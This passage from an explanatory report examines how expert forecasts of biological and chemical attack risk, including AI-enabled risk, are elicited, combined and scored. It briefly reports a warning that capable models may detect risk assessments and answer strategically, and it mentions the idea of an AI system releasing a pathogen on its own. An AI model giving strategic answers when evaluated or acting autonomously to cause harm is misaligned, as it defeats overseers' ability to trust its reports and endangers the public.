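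The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputed the warning in February 2010, almost four years before the deadline. It argued that the anthrax in the 2001 letters seemed to come from an American biodefence laboratory far more capable than any terrorist. It wanted threat assessments to consider social and political obstacles as well as technical ones. Later events fit its view better than the commission's, but it did not give a probability of an attack, so its forecast cannot be scored either.

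The most recent of these forecasts is in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), an article in *Science*. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and may then revise their own. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), a talk to the biological weapons treaty's member states, describes two rounds with 59 American experts in fields from biology to counterterrorism. The experts estimated the chance that a large-scale biological attack, meaning one that affected at least 100 people, would happen within ten years. Their answers ranged from 1% to 100% and averaged 57.5%, but they agreed that terrorists and other non-state groups were more likely than states to use biological weapons.

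The ten years ended in 2025 without any known attack on that scale. This question was clearer than Lugar's, but its threshold gives odd results. The Oregon attack would count as large-scale but not the anthrax letters, unless "affected" includes everyone who took antibiotics as a precaution.

The ten-year periods in the Lugar and Boddie surveys hardly overlap, so together they cover about two decades. Someone who believed the average answer both times would have put the chance of no attack of the kind forecast in either period at about 29%, compared with about 90% for someone who said 5% both times. The absence of such an attack was therefore roughly three times as likely under the lower forecast. That is a good reason to discount the experts' averages, but it is far from proof that they were wrong.

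Some warnings are too vague even for this kind of comparison. In Amy Smithson's survey of American policy-makers, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, respondents called the biological threat "grave", and a majority thought an attack more likely within ten years than within five. No outcome could prove that second judgement wrong, because any attack within five years is also within ten.

### Probabilities step by step

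Experts also supplied probabilities for the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk, which divided an attack into a series of steps and used their estimates for each one. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. The committee objected, among other things, that it treated terrorists' choices as chance events with fixed probabilities.

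Suppose experts think an attacker has a 60% chance of choosing agent A and a 40% chance of choosing agent B. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against A, a sensible attacker will switch to B, but a model with fixed probabilities will still give A 60%. The committee wanted models in which the attacker responds to defences. Lugar's questions had a related weakness, because a single number cannot show how an expert thought attackers would react to new precautions.

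Breaking a problem into steps can change an expert's mind. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described asking a former Soviet weapons scientist, soon after the anthrax letters, whether terrorists could produce an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or obtain, and by the end he had decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

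If Lugar's respondents answered as quickly as these scientists first did, some of their estimates were probably too high. But the exercise can also make estimates too low, because someone listing obstacles may not think of ways around them.

### Why attacks are rare

Attacks may have been rare because motive, skill and usefulness seldom coincide, which would also explain why almost none of the thousands of biology PhDs trained in the United States each year attack anyone. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* goes further and calls it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons to cause mass casualties. It argues that policy-makers had treated the threat as imminent without much analysis of who the attackers might be.

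The other explanation is that attackers were limited mainly by skill, a limit that AI could loosen. The best example is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that wanted to kill on a large scale and had money and trained scientists. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, and when it turned to sarin it bungled the release. If better advice would have prevented such mistakes, past attacks are a poor guide to the risk once everyone can get that advice.

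GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk in a scenario where AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a complex pathogen by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and produced similar median estimates, but with a lot of uncertainty.

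The effect of added skill also depends on what else an attacker lacks. Montague, whose estimate of 40 to 70 capable Americans appeared earlier, began with 400,000 to 700,000 people in relevant work. He assumed that one in ten had the crucial know-how, that one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for long enough. If AI gave everyone in the original group the know-how, his estimate would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. The rest would still lack the equipment or enough unsupervised time. Sharkey, whose estimate was much higher, disagreed with him partly about whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night, a question unrelated to AI.

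The two explanations are compatible. Even if the motive is rare, ten times as many capable people would mean ten times as many attackers, provided that the newly capable were as likely to attack as trained biologists. If Amodei is right that trained people have a lot to lose, the newly capable would be more likely to attack, and the number of attackers would increase more than tenfold.

Failed plots would help to show whether skill or motive was the main limit on past attacks. If it was skill, police files should contain many people who seriously tried to make a mass-casualty weapon and got stuck, and if it was motive, few. The count of 123 biological events is little use here without knowing what each person intended. So many attempts causing so few deaths could reflect a lack of skill, but someone who mails poison to an enemy is not trying to start an epidemic.

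The weapons chosen by violent people with scientific training are another source of evidence. If these people usually choose guns and bombs, lack of skill was not what kept them from biological weapons. The spread of AI will also provide a test. If AI removes an important barrier, untrained plotters should get further than they used to, even if their number stays the same. Cases involving chatbots may show this sooner than a count of successful attacks, since a year without a successful attack proves very little.

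### Chemical attacks as an earlier test

Forecasts about chemical attacks can be checked sooner than forecasts about biological attacks because chemical attacks are more frequent. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism* counted 353 incidents over 52 years, or about seven a year. The annual number rose to 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five in 2020 and 2021. Anyone who had expected the rise to continue would have seen within a few years that they were wrong.

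An effect of AI would also show up sooner. If AI doubled the number of incidents from five a year to ten, there would be about 30 in three years instead of 15, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. By contrast, at GovAI's higher figure of 1.0% a year, a lone attacker would cause an epidemic about once a century.

Proving that AI had caused the increase would be harder. The yearly count fell by more than 80% between 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it can change a lot for reasons other than AI. Half of the incidents happened in South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, where a war could easily double the number.

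Forecasters who predict the yearly count of incidents well may still be poor judges of catastrophic chemical attacks. They would also need to know how often an incident kills hundreds of people, and most incidents are far too small to help estimate that.

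## How judgements about rare attacks are elicited, combined and scored

The forecasts in the Lugar and Boddie surveys were high, so two decades without an attack of the kind forecast counted against them. Many current estimates are far lower, and events can hardly test them. One forecaster might put the chance of a human-caused epidemic (a large outbreak that people start by accident or on purpose) at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%, figures taken from a survey described in the next section. The second forecaster expects such epidemics five times as often, and a government that believed her would have reason to spend far more on prevention.

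### Grading a single probability

Proper scoring rules are formulas for grading forecasts. They are designed so that people expect to score best by stating what they really believe. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. In the formulas below, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better for both scores.

- Brier score: (p − o)²
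- Logarithmic score: −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Over one year the two forecasters would score as follows:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 | 0.003 | 5.81 |
| 1.5% | 0.000225 | 0.970 | 0.015 | 4.20 |

The higher forecast scores worse by a tiny margin in a year without an epidemic, but better by more than a hundred times that margin in a year with one.

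If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on p, and the second is smallest when she states q, so the score is proper. Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and o, someone who believed 1.5% would expect a penalty of about 0.030 for stating 1.5% and only 0.015 for stating zero.

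For rare events, the Brier score gives forecasters very little incentive to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is 1.5% but reports zero raises her expected penalty by 0.000225. If an organiser paid $1,000 minus $1,000 times the score, the lie would cost her about 23 cents on average. The logarithmic score is much harsher, because the penalty for reporting zero is infinite if the event happens. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that even a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only from people who want the highest average payment and do not mind risk.

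The choice of scoring rule can also change which forecaster scores better. Suppose the true chance is 0.8% a year. In the long run, the 0.3% forecaster will do better on the Brier score, because 0.8 is closer to 0.3 than to 1.5. The 1.5% forecaster will do better on the logarithmic score, which for small probabilities depends mainly on ratios, because 1.5% is less than twice the true chance while 0.3% is little more than a third of it. Researchers often find that the choice of rule hardly matters, but they usually compare only a few popular rules. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, tried a wider range on forecasts of world events and found that their conclusions varied greatly with the rule.

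### Why waiting does not settle the matter

Ten years without an epidemic would have a probability of 97% under the lower forecast and 86% under the higher one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.13. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally credible should then give the lower one a 53% chance of being right. Reaching a ratio of 10, which most people would call fairly strong evidence, would take about 190 years without an epidemic.

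Even that assumes the yearly chance stays the same for 190 years, while AI models change every few months. An actual epidemic would be more informative, because it would be five times as likely under the higher forecast. Cancelling out its effect would take about 133 years without another one. But investigators would have to agree that people had caused it, and they have not agreed on the origin of COVID-19.

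An organiser also cannot easily promise to pay for accuracy after a catastrophe. Lehmann compares this to asking an employee for the chance that her firm will go bankrupt next quarter. A bankrupt firm cannot pay her, so she does best by saying that bankruptcy is impossible. A forecaster who expects to enjoy her prize only if there is no major epidemic has the same reason to give such an epidemic a probability of zero.

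### Substitutes for waiting

Most forecasting tournaments rely on questions that resolve within months. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 20% chance, another gives each 40%, and 40% is right. It would typically take about 22 questions to reach a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the second forecaster, whereas reaching that ratio for epidemics would take 190 years. Organisers can quickly learn who is good at short-run questions, but those questions may have little to do with catastrophes. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) called proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive".

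Experimenters who study harmful uses of AI face a similar problem because they must replace a dangerous task with a safe one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers first check whether results on the safe task predict results on other tasks that resemble it. One example threshold is that the safe task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in new data. Tournament organisers could similarly check whether people who forecast next year's chemical incidents well also forecast the next laboratory trial well. They could not check the final step, from forecasting trials to forecasting a catastrophic epidemic. A later section examines whether good short-run forecasters hold particular views about long-run risk.

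A conditional forecast tied to a measurable trigger is another substitute. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report about AI in general, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. For biology, the trigger might be a model matching virologists on a written test. Once that happens, everyone knows which of a forecaster's probabilities applies, and a government can act on a plan it made earlier, but the probability itself is as hard to test as before.

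Readers may also mistake a conditional forecast for a causal claim. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believed that masks saved lives might still predict more deaths if the government imposed a mandate, because governments were more likely to impose mandates when many people were dying.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead a careless reader into thinking that a law on DNA screening would encourage attacks when it would reduce them. Suppose a forecaster thinks two situations are equally likely. In one, the yearly chance of an attack is 3% without the law, and legislators have an 80% chance of passing it. In the other, the chance of an attack is 0.5% without the law, and they have a 20% chance of passing it. The law would halve the risk in both. Her forecast should then be 1.25% if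 the law passes and 1.0% if it does not, because legislators are more likely to pass it when the risk is high.

The gap between a forecast with highly capable AI and one without it does not necessarily measure the effect of AI, because a world with such models might also have cheaper laboratory equipment. Karger and colleagues avoid this confusion by asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed, although nobody can ever observe the answer.

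Experts' judgements can be checked for consistency even if no attack has occurred. The chance of an epidemic that kills a million people cannot be higher than the chance of one that kills at least 100,000, and a chance of 1.5% a year implies about 14% over ten years. In Lugar's survey, the median answer for a major chemical attack was the same over ten years as over five. A single expert who gave the same answer for both periods would be ruling out a first attack in years six to ten.

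Inconsistent answers can't all be right, but passing a consistency check doesn't rule out error. Someone who answers 0% to every question will pass every check. The forecasters who gave yearly figures of 0.3% and 1.5% will also both pass if they work out the implications of those figures correctly.

### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring measures forecasts against other people's judgement instead of the unknown answer. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two groups that cannot communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and reach a sensible answer, the best way to win is to do the same.

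Forecasters under this scheme can also settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match, and each can say zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none can gain by changing her answer alone. The problem disappears if the other two know that one of them always does the modelling and they expect careful research to lead to the same figure, because they can then match her only by doing it too.

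Karger and colleagues tested the idea by asking 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, $100 prizes went to the five people with the best accuracy scores. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a lottery picked the winners.

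Typical participants in the first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, with standardised errors of −0.53 and −0.52 (lower is better). The lottery group did worse, at −0.34, and the superforecasters did best, at −0.87. People who predicted the panel did slightly worse than those scored against real outcomes on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates.

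This result comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it supports the method more for oil prices than for epidemics. As Lehmann observes, the participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of skilled forecasters rather than one another's. They had good reason to think this panel would be close to the truth about the following month. No panel has a comparable record on deliberate epidemics, so people predicting a panel's answer on that subject might simply guess the conventional view.

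Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers when the truth is unknown. He found the evidence for them sparse and weak, and he did not yet recommend them for policy, largely because participants struggle to understand how their answers affect their pay. In one experiment he describes, however, scoring people against the combined forecasts of others improved accuracy on low-probability questions about as much as using the Brier score did.

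Private information is a particular problem in biosecurity. An expert may know from classified work that a certain obstacle is easier to overcome than outsiders think. If nobody in the other group knows this, she will come closer to their median by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people independently had a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them missed it would be only 0.5%. This helps when the information is in an obscure article, but not when it is classified and nobody on the team is cleared to read it.

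### Asking a panel

The Delphi method, which Boddie and colleagues used for their survey, organises the exchange of views among experts without rewarding them for agreement. A typical exercise goes as follows:

1. A facilitator defines the event and the period precisely, and gives every expert the same background material.
2. Each expert privately gives a probability or a range, with reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates the answers and the reasons without names.
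4. The experts privately revise their answers, and the facilitator may repeat the exchange until the answers stop changing much.
5. The facilitator combines the final answers and, ideally, reports how far apart they still are.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor, and written reasons let a virologist learn from a terrorism researcher. But experts may also move towards the middle because they dislike being outliers, which would narrow the final range without making it more accurate. Boddie's experts did not have this problem, since their final answers still covered almost the whole scale.

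When answers are that far apart, the combined estimate depends heavily on the method used. Suppose three experts say 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their average is 7%, almost entirely because of the third expert, while their median is 1%. Some forecasters instead average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 1.3%. A newspaper could honestly report the panel's estimate as either 1% or 7%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed methods for eliciting expert judgement. According to the paper, expert panels take a lot of time and money and usually need an experienced facilitator. Experts also struggle to give informed answers when they have no earlier data to calibrate themselves against, and a well-run Delphi exercise cannot supply that data.

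### Weighting experts by their answers

Risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge how uncertain their own knowledge is. Before asking about the real subject, an analyst asks each expert a series of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a best guess and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the answer.

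The analyst then computes two scores for each expert. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, match the answers as badly as this one did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert cannot do well just by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen minimum.

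Suppose three experts each answer 20 seed questions. If an expert is well calibrated, about two of the correct answers should fall outside her ranges. The table shows the experts' results. The correct answers that fall inside their ranges are split almost evenly above and below their best guesses. The information scores are invented for the example.

| Expert | Answers outside range | Calibration | Information | Share of weight | Yearly chance of an attack |
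|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 82% | 0.5% |
| B | 6 of 20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 18% | 2% |
| C | 12 of 20 | 0.000001 | 3.5 | 0% | 10% |

The simple average of the experts' estimates is 4.2%. Weighting each estimate by the expert's score gives about 0.8%, because this method discards the estimate from expert C, whose narrow ranges often missed the true value.

Small changes in the seed questions can matter almost as much. If two more answers had fallen inside B's ranges, her calibration score would have risen from 0.10 to 0.62. She would then have 56% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 1.3%. Analysts should therefore repeat the calculation leaving out individual questions, and publish how much the result changes.

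The seed questions also have to resemble the real one. Trivia about virology would show only who knows virology. Good seed questions on this subject might include:

- how many chemical incidents an existing database will list for the current year
- what score the next leading AI model will get on a test of laboratory troubleshooting
- what share of novices will complete a task in a trial whose results are still unpublished
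- how many people convicted of planning mass-casualty attacks in a given decade had scientific training
- how many laboratory-acquired infections a country's regulator recorded last year

Each seed question tests a different part of the problem, so an analyst could give a criminologist most of the weight on attempts and a virologist most of the weight on laboratory success. Such questions are limited in number because a trial result can't be used as a seed once the experts have read it. Even a perfect set would test how well people estimate observable counts and percentages, not whether they can tell a yearly chance of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

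### Multiplying along a chain

Risk modellers often ask for several probabilities and multiply them, rather than asking for one overall probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines yearly risk as the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm if it does. It then divides the probability of success into stages, each with its own probability given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones.

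Small disagreements about each stage of an attack compound when the probabilities are multiplied, as they do across the five claims in Amodei's warning. Suppose an attack has five stages, and one expert thinks an attacker has a 20% chance of passing each stage while another thinks 40%. The first expert's estimate for the whole attack is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, and the second's is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, which is 32 times higher.

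A 32-fold difference requires all the errors to point the same way. If an expert is too high by a factor of two on some stages and too low by the same factor on others, much of the error cancels. With independent errors of about this size, the total would typically be wrong by a factor of about five. But experts' errors are seldom independent. Someone who overestimates amateurs at one stage will probably do so at the next, and a panel that has read the same reports may share the mistake. Many models simulate thousands of combinations of plausible stage probabilities to produce a range for the total. If they draw the stage probabilities independently, that range will be too narrow.

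Dependence between the stages themselves can have an even larger effect. Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of five stages, while the other 90% are unskilled and have a 10% chance at each. Averaged over all attackers, the chance of passing each stage is 18%. Multiplying the five 18% chances together gives about 0.02%, or one success in 5,300 attempts. But about 5.9% of attempts would actually succeed, roughly 300 times as many, and almost all of those successes would come from skilled attackers.

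The multiplication is sound if, at each stage, the experts estimate the chance of success for attackers who have passed the earlier stages. In this example, attackers have an 18% chance of passing the first stage, but those who pass it have a 50% chance of passing the second, because most of the unskilled have dropped out. The chance rises to 82% at the third stage and about 90% at the last two. The product of those five figures is 5.9%. An expert who instead pictures an average attacker at every stage will badly underestimate the total.

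Jackson and colleagues found that most current models assume the probabilities they combine are independent, which is "rarely justified". Anterola and colleagues try to prevent this mistake by making separate estimates for attackers with different levels of skill. Modelling the connections properly is laborious, because five probabilities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten have 45. AI adds another connection, since a language model that is good at helping with one stage is likely to be good at helping with others. If it raised the chance of success by half at each of five stages, the overall chance would rise more than sevenfold.

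Alternative routes also raise the overall probability. If an attacker can pass a stage in any of three independent ways, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance of passing is 49%. A model that includes only one of these routes will put it at 20%. An analyst can also lower the overall probability just by dividing the work into more stages. An expert who has no idea and writes 50% for every stage will give an overall probability 32 times lower with ten stages than with five, for the same attack.

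Chain models may be more reliable for comparing defences than for estimating the risk. If a safeguard halves the chance of passing one stage, it halves the overall probability for both of the experts who differed by a factor of 32, provided that attackers cannot switch to another route. More generally, Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can disagree widely about expected damage and still rank the possible precautions in the same order.

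### Baselines that nobody can test

To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, a modeller first needs to know the risk without it. In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues could start from surveys of victims, reported losses and tests in which AI systems attack simulated networks. For example, they use an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly global cost of cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Such estimates are rough, but new data can show when they are wrong.

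Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent for biology. They put the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero. Such attacks are a much narrower category than the 123 events described earlier. Nobody has observed how often a serious attempt gets through every stage, and the harm from a successful one is hypothetical. The stage probabilities are therefore "structured expert priors", meaning carefully collected opinions. More careful elicitation may make them clearer, but analysts have no record of outcomes that could show whether they are right.

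Anterola and colleagues calculated an expected cost for cyberattacks but declined to calculate one for biological attacks. They said that experts would first have to estimate the chance of success at every stage, with and without AI, using a method that different companies accepted. Each published study they reviewed met some of these conditions, but none met all. A company that announces a precise yearly risk of AI-enabled biological attack is therefore relying mainly on opinion, even if it used an elaborate model to produce the figure.

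Jackson and colleagues compare AI risk modelling with flood insurance, where actuaries can check their models against flood records. Risk modellers cannot do this for AI catastrophes, and waiting for enough catastrophes to test the models would defeat their purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by using a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps people with one stage. In the five-stage example, an exact measurement of one stage would cut the possible disagreement from a factor of 32 to a factor of 16, which still leaves most of the uncertainty.

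They also recommend changing each input in turn to see which ones move the result. If doubling an estimate barely changes the total, experts need not debate it further. In a pure chain, however, doubling the estimate for any stage doubles the total, so this test singles out a stage only if experts are much less sure about it than about the rest.

The baseline may become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become difficult to find as criminals and scientists start to use AI for ordinary work. Researchers may then have to create the comparison themselves by recruiting volunteers and denying some of them access to a model.

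### Language models as simulated experts

People who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are scarce and their time is expensive, so some risk modellers have begun to use language models as simulated experts. A modeller might tell a model to answer as a specialist, give it the results of a capability test and ask for the probability that an attacker would pass a certain stage. The modeller can repeat this with several roles and have the simulated experts revise their answers, as in a Delphi exercise.

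Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were divided over using models to make estimates. Some objected that the method was new and lacked evidence, but there was also strong interest in testing it. In some studies, models' estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known answers. Other researchers found that models were biased towards well-documented subjects and that different models gave inconsistent answers. Deliberate biological attacks are poorly documented, so the method may be weakest for them.

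A close match between simulated and human experts would be only limited evidence that the simulated estimates are accurate. Human experts disagree widely about these risks, and their estimates have not been checked either. A language model has probably read much of what they have published, so it may be repeating their opinions. Asking more simulated experts will not help much if they all run on the same model. If the errors of ten such experts have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their estimates is about as informative as asking 1.1 independent experts.

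Using AI to judge the danger of AI is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may detect when somebody is using them to assess risk, and that their answers may then become biased or strategic. Policy-makers may therefore distrust the results even if the models forecast well.

Seed questions can test simulated experts, as they do human ones. The answers must have become known only after the model's training ended, because otherwise the model may reproduce them from its training data. New trial results and test scores would qualify for a few months, until developers trained the next model on text that included them.

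## Surveys and tournaments on the size of the risk

Many of the numbers people quote for this risk come from three large surveys since 2022. Their estimates range from 0.01% to 21%, partly because the organisers asked about different events over different periods.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students, according to Williams. The experts came from academic departments, laboratories and organisations that study threats to humanity's survival. The institute also posted a notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worry about such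 threats.

Participants debated most questions in teams and tried to persuade one another. They answered the gravest ones privately, in surveys before and after the tournament, and gave no reasons, because the institute feared that written arguments might spread dangerous ideas. A catastrophe meant that a pathogen killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median answers in the final survey:

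| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The experts' median estimate for an engineered catastrophe was about four times the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was a hundred times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that the experts thought one engineered catastrophe in three would end humanity, and the superforecasters one in 80. Most of the hundredfold gap therefore comes from disagreement over whether a pathogen that had killed 800 million people would go on to kill nearly everyone. This disagreement has little bearing on Amodei's warning about an attack that kills millions.

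Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, over four months of argument, neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. On extinction from engineered pathogens, the groups moved further apart. The superforecasters' median fell about tenfold during the tournament, while the experts' rose slightly. Dropouts do not explain this, because the same thing happened among those who answered both surveys. If discussion alone can move an estimate tenfold, people do not hold such small probabilities very firmly.

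*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard on biological catastrophe, on the grounds that many capable people thought hard about the questions, heard from experts and had incentives to do well. That is a fair case for the superforecasters' figures, although their record comes from short-run questions. It is much weaker for the experts' figures, because only seven of the 14 experts completed the final survey. Their median is therefore one person's answer, the fourth-highest. Even if the seven had been a random sample of biorisk experts, the 95% confidence interval for the whole profession's median would run from their lowest answer to their highest.

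### More danger but fewer attacks

The tournament also had optional questions about how a biological disaster might begin. Experts expected 3.4 uses of a biological weapon that killed more than 1,000 people by 2050, and superforecasters expected two. For attacks that killed more than 100,000, superforecasters gave the higher forecasts. They expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others, while the experts' median was zero for both.

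The experts' answers of zero are hard to reconcile with their other answers. They estimated a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, by 2100. The superforecasters estimated a 4% chance.

Williams suggests two explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Or the experts may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

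The different end dates might also explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10.25% by 2100 would mean almost 4% by 2050. Accidents could account for the rest, since a pathogen engineered for research might escape from a laboratory. Yet the experts expected slightly fewer deadly escapes by 2050 than the superforecasters did (0.5 versus 0.68).

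A simpler possibility is that some experts misread the question. Someone who sees a 5% chance of one huge attack should give 0.05 as the expected number of attacks, but could easily write zero because it is the most likely number. Superforecasters have more practice with such questions. A different set of experts may also have answered the attack questions, since experts could skip them. With so few experts, the median could change if a few people switched between zero and a small fraction.

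### Adding AI to the question

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a later study that asked directly about AI. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research (work with physical biological materials).

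They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios about what AI might be able to do by early 2026. One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. These were the experts' medians:

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
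| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

At the minimum death toll of 100,000, an annual chance of 0.3% means 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.5% means 1,500. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers, which is some evidence that the experts were not simply exaggerating the importance of their own subject. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the groups differed most about the most extreme outcome.

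The last row assumes that developers keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against users who try to get round their refusals, and that major economies require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the experts' opinion, these precautions would together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths of the increase. Their estimate is not a measurement of how well the safeguards work, and it does not apply to a capable model that anyone can download.

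### A cause or a sign of progress?

AI had already met the VCT condition by April 2025, years earlier than most participants expected. This might suggest that the experts' current forecast should be 1.5%, and the arithmetic supports that for a single expert who gave both median answers. Her overall forecast of 0.3% must be a weighted average of her forecasts with and without the test result. She therefore cannot have thought the result more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%, and she should have raised her forecast when it happened.

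However, she might reasonably stop short of 1.5%. She may have treated a high score on a written test mainly as a sign that AI was advancing quickly, not as a direct cause of risk. For example, she might have seen a 10% chance of fast progress, with a yearly epidemic risk of 1.8%, and a 90% chance of slow progress, with a risk of 0.13%. If AI had an 80% chance of matching the virologists under fast progress and a 2% chance under slow progress, her overall forecast would be 0.3% and her forecast given a match would be 1.5%. These are the study's medians, even though in this example the ability that the test measures adds nothing to the risk. If the score then came from a narrow improvement in answering virology questions, it would be weaker evidence of general AI progress than she had assumed.

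The influenza scenario comes much closer to describing a cause of the risk, because it assumes that millions of people could make a virus. It is also far more alarming than a test score, but the experts' median for it was slightly lower, at 1.25% compared with 1.5%. The difference may be noise in a panel of this size, but it suggests that some experts responded to the general idea that AI has become dangerous without weighing each condition separately. Whether a condition causes the risk matters for policy, because making models refuse virology questions will reduce the risk only if their answers contribute to it.

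The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later survey, linked to a laboratory trial, in which forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with only a doubling of the epidemic risk.

### What a median hides

A median is the middle answer, with half the panel above it and half below. Quartiles show how spread out the answers are. A quarter of the answers lie at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter at or above the upper one. The two invented panels below, each with 11 experts, have the same median.

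| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Panel B | 0.02% | 0.3% | 3% | 1.8% |

The experts in Panel A largely agree. In Panel B, some expect an epidemic once in 5,000 years or less often, while others expect one every 33 years or more often. A government could safely plan around Panel A's median, but before planning around Panel B's, it should find out what the experts at each extreme know or assume that those at the other do not.

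The institute's summary of the 2025 study shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts, but readers can easily mistake it for the spread of opinion. For 46 people, it runs roughly from the 17th-lowest answer to the 30th, so about a third of the panel answered below it and another third above it.

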